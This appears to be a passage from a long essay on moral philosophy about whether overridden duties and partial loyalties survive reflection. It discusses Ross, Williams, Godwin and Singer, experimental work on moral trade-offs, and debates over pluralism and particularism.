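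Earl Conee and Terrance McConnell objected that this version assumes what it is meant to prove. Everyone agrees that the student should feel bad, but guilt, unlike regret, includes the thought that one has done wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain without thinking that she did wrong. Anyone who insists that the student feels guilt rather than regret must already believe that he did wrong. Philippa Foot argued in 1983 that people can also feel guilty about something they are sure is right, so even guilt doesn't prove wrongdoing.

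The medic example is a problem for the modest version too. Her regret is fitting because pain is bad, and a utilitarian would share it, so her regret doesn't show that any separate duty remained. Fives (2024) similarly argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on an overridden reason.

The island promise is a better test than the amputation. Once the hospital has the money, the woman can't be regretting her friend's disappointment or a loss of trust, because neither occurred. Either the promise still counts for her or her regret is a habit that no longer has a reason. Many psychologists think that emotions like guilt are automatic responses that discourage people from breaking norms. That could explain such a habit, since these emotions would then tend to arise even when someone breaks a norm for a good reason. The woman has to decide whether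 her regret is fitting, and she can't settle that just by noticing that she feels it.

Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, instead proposes that people deliberate on the assumption that every moral conflict has a solution, and reproach themselves when they fail to find one. This explanation fits Sartre's student better than the woman with the fortune, who has found an answer and may still feel uneasy.

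### Whether conflict makes a moral code inconsistent

In 1980 the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that when a person's principles conflict, it doesn't follow that at least one of them is false. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in all circumstances. A defence lawyer, for example, has to keep her client's secrets and be candid with the court. These duties conflict when a client lies under oath, but they wouldn't in a world where clients never lied. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, this is no comfort to a lawyer whose client has just lied. But it does mean that she can break one of the rules without concluding that it was never a real rule.

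Marcus's reply protects the intuition about the promise from competing duties, but not from utilitarianism. As instructions, "do the most good" and "keep your promises" are consistent, because in a lucky enough world nobody would have to choose between them. But utilitarianism also claims that only well-being matters in itself, which can't be true in any world where promises matter in themselves. So the reply helps people like Ross, who accept several basic duties, more than people who accept only one.

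The view that both obligations hold in full still faces a logical difficulty. If Mary ought to go to the airport and ought to go to the gym, it seems that she ought to do both. But she can't, and philosophers usually assume that nobody ought to do the impossible. Williams avoided the contradiction by denying that two separate obligations add up to an obligation to do both. Beirlaen considers this too drastic, because some obvious conclusions depend on combining obligations. If Smith's country requires him to fight or do alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight, then he ought to do the alternative service. Beirlaen proposes that we combine obligations only when the person can meet both.

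Even that doesn't remove every contradiction. If Mary ought to go to the gym, and going there means not going to the airport, it seems she ought not to go to the airport, although she promised to. Ross can avoid both problems by saying that Mary ought to keep only the weightier promise, although the other still counts. A minor intuition survives if it still counts in this way when it is outweighed.

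### The lorry driver

Williams later described a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. A witness might be horrified by the death, but the driver is also horrified that he caused it. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Sussman (2014) places it between remorse and ordinary regret. Like remorse, it can be felt only by the person who did the act, but it doesn't presuppose that he was at fault.

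If the driver said that the death was terrible but not his fault, and that he owed the parents no apology, he might be correct. Still, it is hard to imagine anyone being so detached about having killed a child.

His case makes it harder to argue from regret to a surviving obligation. He drove carefully and met all his duties, so his regret can't be a sign of an overridden obligation. Lane (2025), in *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, uses this kind of feeling to reconcile the intuition that an act can't be wrong if it is right all things considered with the intuition that distress can be fitting after such an act. Lane argues that distress can be fitting even when nobody did wrong, drawing on what the philosopher Susan Wolf calls the "nameless virtue", a readiness to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions even beyond what one is to blame for.

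On the usual account of agent-regret, the driver regrets what he did because he regrets the death that resulted. Wojtowicz argues in *The Purity of Agent-Regret* that people can feel agent-regret without regretting the result. The woman with the fortune may be an example, if she is glad that the hospital has the money but sorry that she broke her word in order to give it.

### Making it up to someone

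Ross thought that someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person she promised. Suppose a woman has agreed to help a friend move house, but on the way she stops to drive an injured stranger to hospital. If keeping the promise is worth 5 to her and helping the stranger is worth 100, the promise is easily outweighed. By evening the stranger is safe, and she could make up for most of what she owed her friend by apologising and spending Sunday unpacking boxes. If she counts that effort as 2, the promise now has enough weight to decide what she does.

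An observer still couldn't be sure that the promise was her reason, because she may just want her friend to keep trusting her. Simon Blackburn, another philosopher, points out that people make similar gestures even when their duties don't conflict. A coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda will probably encourage Belinda and give her some tips, out of ordinary decency.

It would be more telling if the woman from the island gave the fortune to the hospital and then sent the jockey club a small cheque from her own savings, without telling anyone why. Under Smart's theory, she should send that money to the hospital too, unless she needed to send the cheque to relieve her own unease.

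Few experiments have directly tested whether people feel guilty or offer compensation after causing harm they consider justified. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* reviews related experiments by Levine and colleagues, in which people judged it acceptable to break a property rule if the owner could be compensated. This suggests the owner's claim still matters to people when they approve of breaking the rule. But in these experiments the prospect of payment helps justify the breach, whereas Ross's promise-breaker would be justified even without compensation and owes something afterwards.

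Regret can also persist without changing what a person does. Some perpetrators of mass killings were distressed by what they did and carried on. Lane mentions an episode of the television series *The West Wing* in which the US president orders the assassination of a foreign official who supports terrorism. The episode presents the killing as justified, and its last scene shows the president sitting in darkness, apparently in distress. We can't tell from his distress whether his objection to assassination still influences him. It would be more informative to know whether he would have the official arrested instead if that were just as easy.

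### Judgments that give something to both sides

In the cases so far, the overridden obligation could affect what someone did only after the conflict was over. In many real conflicts, a person can partly satisfy both sides. For *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) designed such a dilemma and gave it to 1,745 American adults.

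Participants considered a war in which the country certain to win could shorten the fighting by bombing civilians. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers would die if it bombed nobody, and almost none would die if it killed 4 million civilians. It could also choose something in between, such as killing 2 million civilians and losing 3 million soldiers. Participants chose the outcome that felt morally right to them.

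Each person answered 21 scenarios, which varied the number of people at risk, and then answered them again with one change to the story. At first, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the second version, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Altogether, 71% of participants chose an intermediate outcome at least once. The table shows how people answered in each version. The remaining 5% to 8% switched between the two extremes.

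| Version | Compromised at least once | Always saved the most lives | Always spared every civilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group willing | 64% | 17% | 14% |
| Civilians supported the war | 57% | 29% | 9% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 47% | 10% | 36% |

Most people who compromised did so repeatedly, so they weren't just clicking the wrong button now and then.

Guzmán and colleagues then tested whether each person's answers were consistent. Suppose that in the scenario above, a woman saves all 6 million soldiers and no civilians, although she could have saved 4 million soldiers and 1 million civilians. In another scenario, she could save 7 million soldiers and no civilians, but saves 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians. She saves civilians only in the second scenario, where more soldiers die as a result. Her choices are inconsistent because the first implies that 6 million soldiers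 are worth more than 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians, and the second implies the opposite.

Participants could contradict themselves in this way up to 152 times across the 21 scenarios. Simulated participants who chose at random did so a median of 61 times. In the basic version, 71% of the real participants never contradicted themselves in this way. Among those who compromised, 59% never did, and 92% did so seven times or fewer.

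In the war dilemma, people gave weight to two conflicting values and remained consistent without deriving either from the other, so coherence doesn't require one value to override the other completely.

The shape of the trade-off matters as much as the weights. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers, which, with one parameter rounded to 2, becomes

v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

Here *c* is the number of civilians spared, *s* is the number of soldiers saved, and α is the weight of civilians. The best outcome is the one with the highest *v*. The estimated α was 0.61 in the basic version, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered.

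The square roots make the first lives saved in each group count most. A separate calculation from this formula shows that someone with α at 0.61 would spare about 51% of the civilians when each civilian death saves 1.5 soldiers, and still about 18% when it saves seven. Without the square roots, the same person would spare all the civilians until each death saved more than about 1.6 soldiers. After that she would spare none, and the weight she gives civilians, though unchanged, would no longer affect her choice.

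If the woman from the island divided the fortune by this formula, giving the promise 1% of the weight and the hospital 99%, the jockey club would get 1% of the money, whereas with simple addition it would get nothing. A faint intuition is therefore much more likely to affect what people do if they treat the first small concession to it as especially valuable. It isn't known whether people treat faint intuitions this way, because the experiment set two important values against each other.

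The results also bear on Cushman and Greene's suggestion that the prohibition on harming people works like an alarm, which people can obey or override but can't weigh against other values. If so, compromises should be rare mistakes. Greene replied that his theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the theory still can't explain why the compromises were so consistent.

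Guzmán and colleagues also argue that the consistency can't come from conscious reasoning, because participants would have had to keep track of as many as 435 comparisons. This seems too strong, because someone who always saved half the soldiers, apart from rounding, would never contradict herself, and anyone can follow that rule deliberately. But that rule can't explain the results as a whole, since participants on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

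*The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* notes that real dilemmas seldom state an exchange rate as clearly as the war scenarios do, so it is uncertain how far people make such trade-offs in ordinary life. Many dilemmas also don't allow a compromise. A bystander must either push the man off the footbridge or leave him alone, and in six of the 21 scenarios, participants had to either spare every civilian or save every soldier. Someone who would have preferred to spare a fifth of the civilians might then spare none, and give the same answer as someone who didn't care about the civilians.

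## Love and loyalty in people who accept impartial morality

Partiality is special concern for one's own family, friends or group. Impartial morality holds that everyone counts equally. The two conflict almost constantly, because most people spend far more on their relatives than on strangers who need the money more. Breaking a promise in an emergency is a single event, but people who accept impartial morality face this conflict repeatedly, even in ordinary acts such as phoning their mother every week.

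### Godwin's burning palace

The English philosopher and novelist William Godwin gave the best-known example in his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). A palace is on fire, and a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fénelon or his chambermaid. Fénelon is about to write *Telemachus*, a veiled attack on the French monarchy that Godwin thought had improved thousands of readers. *William Godwin* (2020), a chapter in a book on Mary Wollstonecraft, explains that Godwin held that a truly benevolent person would save Fénelon even if the chambermaid were his wife or mother. In later editions, Godwin changed the servant to a valet who might be the rescuer's father, but kept the same verdict.

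The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *William Godwin* reprints the later wording, in which Godwin also argues against gratitude. He says two men cannot both be right to prefer their own benefactors, because neither benefactor can be both better and worse than the other. This argument works only if preferring someone means judging him to be better. Two mothers can each put their own child first without disagreeing about which child is worth more. Godwin assumed that a relationship gives people no personal reason to put someone first, which a defender of family loyalty would deny.

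Even so, he allowed people to provide for their families before strangers in ordinary cases, because society was then organised so that each person in need had to depend on someone in particular. But he thought people should do this for the general good, not out of affection.

### What Godwin withdrew and what he kept

Godwin changed his mind about affection. In his 1798 memoir of his late wife, Wollstonecraft, he recommended "individual attachments". He argued that family life offers many small chances to make people happy, and that it may make a person quicker to help strangers. In the preface to his novel *St. Leon* (1799), he said he had wanted for more than four years to revise the earlier chapters of *Political Justice* to reflect this view, but saw no reason to change his principle of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) quotes a note from 1800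 in which he listed "the unqualified condemnation of the private affections" among the three main errors of *Political Justice*.

The clergyman Samuel Parr had attacked Godwin in a sermon against universal benevolence. Godwin replied in *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801) by distinguishing the motive of an action from the criterion that makes it virtuous. People act from feelings, passions and habits, and he now thought that a father should usually look after his child out of love. But he still held that the father's care is virtuous only as far as it adds to the general happiness. The clergyman and wit Sydney Smith, in *Review of Thoughts Occasioned by the Perusal of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon*, approved of Godwin no longer making general utility "the immediate motive to our actions".

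Godwin also returned to the fire. He made three points about a man who saves his father instead of Fénelon:

- Few people would blame him severely, because a love as ready as his leads to many good actions.
- The good of saving Fénelon has to be weighed against the harm of acting against such a valuable habit.
- Saving Fénelon need not be cold arithmetic, since a rescuer could do it out of a passionate love of humanity.

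The second point seems to reopen the question of whom to save, but Godwin also wrote that such cases are too rare to weaken ordinary family affections, whichever way one decides them. If so, saving Fénelon does those affections little harm and remains the better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia also concludes that he never abandoned the case. He regretted using an author as his example, because readers find it hard to get excited about the benefits of unwritten books. He thought they would have accepted the case of Brutus, who had his sons put to death to protect the Roman republic.

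It is hard to tell whether argument or experience changed Godwin's mind. He credited the philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. But he and Wollstonecraft had become lovers in 1796 and married in March 1797, and she died that September after giving birth to their daughter. He had toned down some of his more extreme statements in a second edition at the end of 1795, before the relationship began, so his marriage can't explain the whole change. Godwin himself doubted that arguments alone often change opinions. Writing about former supporters of the French Revolution, he said that beliefs nearly always grow out of temperament and social feelings.

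### Singer and his mother

Peter Singer faced the conflict when his mother developed dementia and he helped pay for her care. Critics pointed out that his principles required him to spend the money where it would do the most good.

Patel (2000), in *My family and other animals*, reports that Singer conceded the money spent on his mother's care could do more good helping people in a developing country who were starving or had an easily preventable disease. He said he didn't claim to do everything he should. He treated whether his mother should be kept alive as a separate question, since he had never held that euthanasia was obligatory for a patient who wasn't suffering, and she wasn't.

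Singer also told an interviewer that his sister shared in the decisions. Bailey reports in *The Pursuit of Happiness* that Singer said his mother might no longer have been alive if he had been solely responsible. This makes it harder to treat the spending as a measure of his own attachment. It doesn't show that he cared little for her, since a loving son can think that a parent's life with dementia has gone on too long.

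In Marchese's *Peter Singer* (2024), Singer explained why he had paid for his mother's care. He said it was "probably not the most utilitarian thing to do", but if he had refused, he would have had to live with the thought that he hadn't looked after her, and leaving his sister to pay would have ruined their warm relationship. He accepted that one could call this self-interested. In Forbes Australia's *The Last Word* (2026), he said that he missed his sister and that his proudest moment was having his children.

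Singer never said that his mother had a stronger moral claim on the money than strangers did. Godwin had revised his theory to make room for affection, but Singer kept his and said there were limits to what he was prepared to do for the greatest good. His stated view no longer included the intuition that he owed his mother special care, but he still spent money in line with it. He probably still felt it too, since someone who felt no duty to his mother would hardly expect to be troubled by neglecting her.

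### Theories that make room for attachment

Many philosophers want an impartial theory that doesn't condemn people for loving their families. Henry Sidgwick justified this love indirectly in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that most people have the power and knowledge to do much good for only a few others, so it is best for everyone if their affections are similarly limited. Godwin had made the same point about a father, who knows his child's character and needs better than a stranger could. Like Hare's two-level view, this argument justifies the attachment only because it is useful.

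The justification also depends on circumstances. An ordinary clerk in Sidgwick's time could do very little for a sick child on another continent, but a clerk today can pay for such a child's medicine from a phone. As it becomes easier to help strangers, Sidgwick's argument supports less favouritism, although people presumably love their children as much as before.

Peter Railton developed the indirect approach in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). His "sophisticated consequentialist" wants to live in whatever way does the most good, but doesn't decide everything by calculating consequences. In Railton's example, Juan and Linda are married but work in different cities. Linda sounds depressed, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her, although the fare could have helped dig a well in a village suffering from drought. He goes because he loves her, without comparing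 her with the villagers. But he would try to change how he lives if he came to believe it was morally indefensible.

Railton can say that the trip was wrong, because the well would have done more good, and that Juan still has the character he ought to have. A man who could leave Linda alone that weekend might be a worse husband and friend in many other ways and do less good over his lifetime. This is close to Godwin's distinction between motive and criterion, but Railton accepts more openly that the best motives will sometimes lead to the wrong act.

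In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler changed the criterion itself by proposing that people may give their own interests and projects extra weight, up to some limit. Suppose the limit is ten times the normal weight. If paying for her mother's care is worth 5 to a woman and the same money would be worth 40 to strangers, she may pay for the care, because 5 × 10 is more than 40. If the money would be worth 60 to strangers, she has to give it to them.

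This protects her from the demand to give away nearly everything. Shelly Kagan objected that, without further rules, it would also allow people to harm others for their own benefit. Anyone who hopes to preserve family loyalty faces another difficulty, because Scheffler says only that the woman *may* favour her mother. She could equally well give the money away. Most people think a daughter *owes* her mother some care, and that a mother whose daughter sends everything to strangers has reason to complain.

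Singer's position in 2024 was less permissive than Scheffler's. He distinguished what a perfectly ethical person would do from what we can reasonably ask of people, perhaps including ourselves. On this view, paying for the care might be a failure that nobody should be blamed for, while on Scheffler's it might not be a failure.

### One thought too many

Bernard Williams thought that such justifications spoil what they are supposed to protect. In a 1976 essay, he described a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might be pleased to find a principle that permits him to save her. But his wife might have hoped that he would be moved simply by the thought that she is his wife. If he is also moved by the thought that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this, he has had "one thought too many".

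The obvious reply is that Juan needn't think about moral theory when he acts. He doesn't consult a theory before buying his ticket, and Godwin said that a man helping his child needn't keep the principle of utility in mind. Similarly, a careful driver obeys the speed limit without reciting the law, though she would slow down if she noticed a lower limit.

This answers the objection about what the man is thinking, but Linda may have a different worry. She knows Juan's commitment to her depends on his belief that commitments like theirs are morally defensible. If the facts about wells and villages changed enough, he would try to become less devoted to her. Railton could answer that almost all love has conditions. A wife may love her husband deeply and still expect to leave him if he turned out to be a murderer, and nobody thinks this makes her love fake.

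In that example, though, the husband would have done something to lose her love, while Juan's love for Linda might end because of a drought that has nothing to do with her. Williams therefore seems right that an indirect justification changes the attachment, even if Juan never notices a difference. In the terms used for the woman with the fortune, Juan has partly reinterpreted his loyalty, since he is now committed to standing by Linda for as long as doing so is part of the best kind of life.

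Singer doesn't accept that personal commitments have the importance Williams gave them. In Walker's *Peter Singer*, an interview, he agrees that a person's projects give that person reasons. For example, someone who wants to surf big waves has a reason to practise on small ones. But he says everyone has a reason to reduce suffering, whether the sufferer is someone they love or a stranger.

### How people judge those who help strangers first

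People who give up partiality also have to live among people who haven't. In *What We Owe to Family* (2020), McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young asked participants to judge people who helped either a relative or a stranger. When there was nobody else to help, participants thought better of those who helped a stranger than of those who helped a relative. But when the person had to choose between the two, they rated those who chose the stranger as less moral and less trustworthy than those who chose the relative. The researchers attributed this to a sense that people have obligations to their families.

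The pattern reversed again for people in roles that require impartiality, and participants preferred the one who helped the stranger. Godwin had argued that everyone should be as impartial as a good judge. These participants seem to have accepted that standard only for officials.

*The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) reports similar results. In one story, a grandmother could give money either to her grandson, to repair his car, or to a charity that fights disease. Participants generally considered people who put family first more moral and trustworthy than those who chose the greater good. This preference was much clearer when participants were choosing a friend or spouse than a political leader.

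These studies measured what people think of others, not whether anyone's own attachments survive reflection. But they suggest one reason people keep acting loyally towards their families, which is that disloyalty damages relationships. Singer expected that refusing to pay would damage his relationship with his sister, and most people who acted on Godwin's principle could expect similar trouble with their own relatives. An intuition against cutting down an old tree lacks this protection, because people rarely lose trust in someone for doing so.

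### Kidney donors and committed givers

Singer told Forbes Australia that his hero was anyone who had donated a kidney to a stranger. In *Social discounting and distance perceptions in costly altruism*, Vekaria and colleagues (2017) asked such donors and a comparison group to imagine a list of 100 people, from the person closest to them down to a near stranger. Participants then chose between keeping a larger sum and sharing a smaller one with someone at a given place on the list. Most people become less generous further down the list, which psychologists call social discounting, but the donors' generosity fell much less steeply.

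This doesn't mean that they cared less about those at the top. Researchers often describe social discounting with the formula

v = V / (1 + kN)

where *V* is what a person would give up for someone as close as possible, *N* is the other person's place on the list, *v* is what she would give up for that person, and *k* shows how steeply her generosity falls. Suppose *V* is $75. With *k* at 0.05, she would give up about $71 for the first person and $12.50 for the hundredth. With *k* at 0.01, the figures are about $74 and $37.50. The second woman is much fairer to strangers and hasn't taken anything from her closest friend.

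With a real budget, money given to a stranger can't also pay a daughter's school fees. The study was also small, and it doesn't show that the donors had reasoned their way to an impartial theory. Some may always have felt this way about strangers.

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, are closer to the people in question. Surveys of them usually measure how much they give to charity, but not how they divide the rest of their money, or their time, between their families and strangers. The movement's best-known pledge is to give 10% of one's income. Singer was giving 20% in 2000. Under his own published formula, which Bailey quotes, a household that earned $100,000 should have given away $70,000. He admitted to Bailey that he wasn't living up to his standards. These figures show that even committed givers keep most of their income, but not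 how much they keep out of love, since people also spend money on themselves.

A few people go much further. Zell Kravinsky, an American property investor, gave away almost all of his $45 million fortune and then donated a kidney to a stranger. He told *The New Yorker* in 2004 that he wasn't sure that two children should die so that one of his own could live. Yet he kept the family home and enough money for his family's ordinary expenses, so even he was less impartial in his spending than in his stated view.

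### Stronger and weaker loyalties

Love for a parent or child is one of the strongest attachments people have. Even some participants in mass killings have spared people they knew. So even if such an attachment survives a philosopher's conviction that everyone counts equally, a faint concern might not. A son also has reasons to visit his mother that don't depend on his moral theory, since he would miss her, she would be hurt and his sister would be furious if he stayed away.

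Godwin's and Singer's weaker loyalties seem to have survived less well than their attachments to family. In what he called a full avowal of his error, Godwin defended close attachments and family life but didn't mention gratitude to a benefactor, which he had earlier said was no part of virtue. He still had little patience with patriotism that consisted of pride in one's own country and hatred of others. Singer paid for his mother's care, but he told Marchese that people shouldn't trust the intuition that they ought to help neighbours in their own affluent community before distant strangers.

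## Philosophers who refuse to systematize ethics

Godwin and Singer had trouble with family loyalty because their theory required every attachment to serve the general good. Some philosophers reject this requirement. They agree that people should examine their values, but deny that doing so has to produce a single theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes value pluralism as the view that there are several distinct moral values, which do not reduce to each other or to one "supervalue". The encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism* describes particularism as the claim that sound moral judgment does not depend on having a suitable set of principles. Anti-theorists oppose the whole project of building a systematic theory to test people's convictions.

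A philosopher can hold one of these views without the others. W. D. Ross was a pluralist who believed in principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, accepts that there are many values but thinks morality can do without principles. Bernard Williams was also a pluralist, but he mainly objected to the authority that theorists claim over everyone else's convictions.

### Ross's list of duties

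Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, listed the basic duties that can outweigh one another, which he called prima facie duties:

- Fidelity: keeping promises, including the implied promise not to lie
- Reparation: making up for wrongs one has done
- Gratitude: returning services
- Justice: seeing that people are as happy as they deserve to be
- Beneficence: improving the condition of others
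- Self-improvement: becoming more virtuous or intelligent
- Non-maleficence: not injuring others

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* explains that Ross then shortened his list of duties to five by treating justice and self-improvement as parts of a general duty to produce as much good as possible.

In one of his examples, someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could instead help the victims of an accident. If the meeting would do the friend 10 units of good, the promise adds 5 units of weight, and the victims would gain 1,000, the person should clearly help the victims. But if a doctor has already treated them, and staying to comfort them would do only 12 units of good, the person should meet the friend, because 10 + 5 is more than 12.

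Ross doubted that anyone could measure good so exactly, but he used similar numbers against utilitarianism. If keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it 1,001, he thought it plainly wrong to break it for the extra unit. Utilitarians answer that breaking it also damages trust. Ross replied that we can raise the benefit of breaking the promise until it slightly exceeds that damage too. The utilitarian then has to recommend breaking the promise for a tiny net gain, and Ross thought hardly anyone believes this.

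He also reported that he had made "a very genuine attempt" to stop believing that promises bind people apart from the good they do, and found that he couldn't. This is direct testimony that an intuition can survive a deliberate effort to remove it, although it comes from a man whose theory depended on the intuition. Smart did give up the belief, and expected only the habit to remain.

In 1939 Ross discussed a case very like Smart's island promise. A dying man entrusts his property to someone who promises to pass it on to a third person, who knows nothing about it. Ross thought it would be outrageous to give the property to someone else who could use it better. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Ross had earlier described keeping a promise as bringing some pleasure or satisfaction to the person to whom it was made. A dead man can't feel either, so Ross's account might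 imply that the duty has lapsed.

Pluralism doesn't automatically protect every minor intuition, either. Ross's duty of beneficence is owed to beings who can have virtue, intelligence or pleasure, and an old tree has none of these. He did not claim his list of basic duties was complete, but he expected them to be few and very general. A man who feels that nobody should cut down one particular tree would have to find something more general behind his feeling before he could add it to the list.

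### Berlin and values without a common measure

Ross thought that careful people could usually judge which duty was weightier. Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, was less optimistic. He held that goods such as liberty and equality conflict at the most basic level, and that people sometimes have no reasoned way to choose between them. According to Levine's *structured moral pluralism (a proposal)*, Berlin still believed that values are objective and that it is a mistake to deny a real one. On this view, someone who drops a genuine value to make her outlook tidier is making a mistake.

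Berlin's readers often call such values incommensurable, but the word is ambiguous. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes values that have no common unit from values that nobody can compare. People can lack a common unit for friendship and money and still know that a close friendship is worth more than a penny.

When two options really are incomparable, a minor value may not be enough to decide between them. Suppose a council is choosing between two plans for its schools, one offering parents more freedom and the other treating children more equally, and neither plan is better than the other. If the plans were exactly equal in value, sparing an old tree on one of the sites would make that plan better. If they are incomparable, the freer plan may still be neither better nor worse than the more equal one, even if it spares the tree. The tree still has value, so if two versions of the freer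 plan differ only in whether the tree survives, the council should choose the one that spares it.

### Dancy and reasons that change sides

Ross thought that breaking a promise always counts against an act, even when the act is right. Dancy denies that a feature must count the same way in every case. He holds that a feature that makes one act better can make another worse and have no bearing on a third.

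The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this first with beliefs. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. In her situation, its looking red is no reason at all to believe it is red, not even an outweighed one. Similarly, an act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour when someone wants to protest against a law that interferes in private life.

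Ross has a good reply to the example about the law. He thought the duty to obey the law came from gratitude, fidelity and beneficence, so it can disappear when none of these applies, while the basic duties stay constant. David McNaughton's *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* gives the example of a parent playing Cheat, a card game in which players have to lie. On Ross's account, lying is normally wrong because it harms someone and breaks an implied agreement to be truthful. The game cancels the agreement and the lie harms nobody, so nothing counts against the lie. To refute Ross, a particularist needs to show that a basic duty, not just a derived one, can count for an act in one case and against it in another.

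Particularism gives isolated intuitions more protection than Ross does in one way and less in another. The man with the tree doesn't need a principle to keep his conviction, but he has no guarantee that the feature he cares about will matter in the next case. If a tree's age doesn't matter there, a particularist may see this as how reasons normally work, and an observer will find it hard to tell whether the man has kept his intuition or dropped it.

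### Williams on what reflection can destroy

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams argued that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. His argument concerned concepts such as cowardice, treachery and chastity, which both describe and evaluate a person or an act. Williams thought that in a traditional society whose members all use such a concept, someone who applies it correctly and for good reasons knows something. If the members start to reflect on why they think in these terms, they may stop using the concept. They then lose the knowledge because they can no longer make the judgments they used to make, not because they have discovered that those judgments were false.

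Defenders of theory can answer that some of this knowledge is no loss. Few people, for example, regret being unable to judge which of their neighbours are unchaste. Williams agreed that reflection also brings understanding, and he didn't think people could return to an unreflective life. But on his account, intuitions can also disappear without a theory overriding them or an argument debunking them. The man with the tree might once have called felling it a desecration. If he gradually stops thinking of anything as sacred, his objection may fade even though nobody argued against it.

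Williams also asked what authority a theory has to discard convictions. He thought that modern people have too few ethical ideas and should keep as many as they can, whereas theorists tend to assume that people have too many, some of them mere prejudices, and that a good theory will reduce the number. A theory depends on people's convictions for its support, so its simplicity alone doesn't justify rejecting the ones it fails to explain.

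### Three objections

Critics of pluralism complain that it can't settle conflicts. H. W. B. Joseph objected in 1931 that our obligations are not a mere "heap", and Rawls thought that without criteria for weighing its principles, a view like Ross's was only "half a conception". Kagan argues that a bare list of principles is arbitrary until something explains it. Brad Hooker offers an explanation. He thinks people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good, and that these rules are much like Ross's duties.

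*An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* answers that having several basic principles doesn't make a theory unsystematic, since Euclid's geometry has five axioms. Ross also gave some general guidance, such as that the duty not to harm people is more stringent than the duty to benefit them. Williams called it "utterly baseless" to assume that people can weigh two considerations only by reducing them to a common one. People weigh beauty against cost, for instance, without treating either as a kind of the other.

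These replies show that people can make reasonable choices without a formula, but not that different people will make the same choice. If two careful people weigh the island promise differently, Ross can only ask them to think again. Hooker's alternative has a drawback too, because it keeps a duty only if teaching it to everyone does enough good, and few minor intuitions would pass that test.

Another objection is that the list may only record how Ross was brought up. He treated the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, much as sense perceptions are the data of science. He allowed people to reject a conviction as illusory, but only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. But those others may come from the same upbringing. McNaughton notes that nothing in the structure of Ross's list rules out a duty of revenge for injuries alongside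 the duty of gratitude for favours. People raised in a culture of blood feuds might find a duty of revenge just as self-evident. The objection is serious, but it doesn't favour utilitarianism, since Smart conceded that childhood conditioning could explain his own view too.

Martha Nussbaum argued in *Why Practice Needs Ethical Theory* (2000) that people need theory to correct prejudice. Everyday judgments already contain crude theories, such as those about the proper role of women, and people who refuse to theorise may keep relying on them. Williams believed that critics could expose prejudice without a theory. A racist who has to defend himself usually relies on false beliefs about the people he despises, and critics can show him that these beliefs are false and that he has a motive for holding them. This works against many prejudices, but not against someone who has his facts right and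 cares less about some people. To criticise him, one has to ask what relevant difference he sees between those people and everyone else, which requires consistency but not a complete theory.

### Why general principles seem truer than they are

Singer's debunking arguments mostly target intuitions about cases. Lerner and Leslie (2013) direct one against principles in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*. They start from generic statements, such as "ducks lay eggs", which are true despite many exceptions. Male ducks don't lay eggs, so "all ducks lay eggs" is false, but people often accept it anyway.

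In experiments by Leslie, Sangeet Khemlani and Sam Glucksberg, adults accepted statements like "all lions have manes" 51% of the time, although only adult males have them. They accepted statements about features that most members of a kind have, such as tigers' stripes, 78% of the time. Ignorance doesn't explain this, because when some participants first took a quiz about which sex has the feature, they answered correctly and still accepted the false generalisation on 19% of trials. The researchers propose that people judge the easier generic statement and reject the universal one only if a counterexample comes to mind.

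Lerner and Leslie think the same thing happens in ethics. "Lying is wrong" is true as a generic statement, and this makes "lying is always wrong" seem true. If so, the fact that a principle sounds right is no reason to prefer it to a conflicting judgment about a case. They would favor the principle only if judgments about other cases support it and there is independent reason to distrust the judgment it contradicts. For example, a man who thinks he did nothing wrong by buying a luxury car instead of giving to charity may be judging selfishly. There would usually be no such reason to reject a faint intuition that doesn't burden other people or make anyone look better.

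The argument would also explain why one story about a surgeon was enough to lower people's agreement with a principle about saving the most lives. But the experiments were mainly about animals and objects. Lerner and Leslie extend them to morality because moral generalisations resemble the ones people get wrong, such as those about lions, but they did not test whether people overgeneralise moral principles in the same way. The argument also challenges Ross's claim that promises *always* carry some weight, since that is a universal generalisation. He could answer that he reached it in the right way, because he thought people first recognise the duty in particular promises and only later form the principle.

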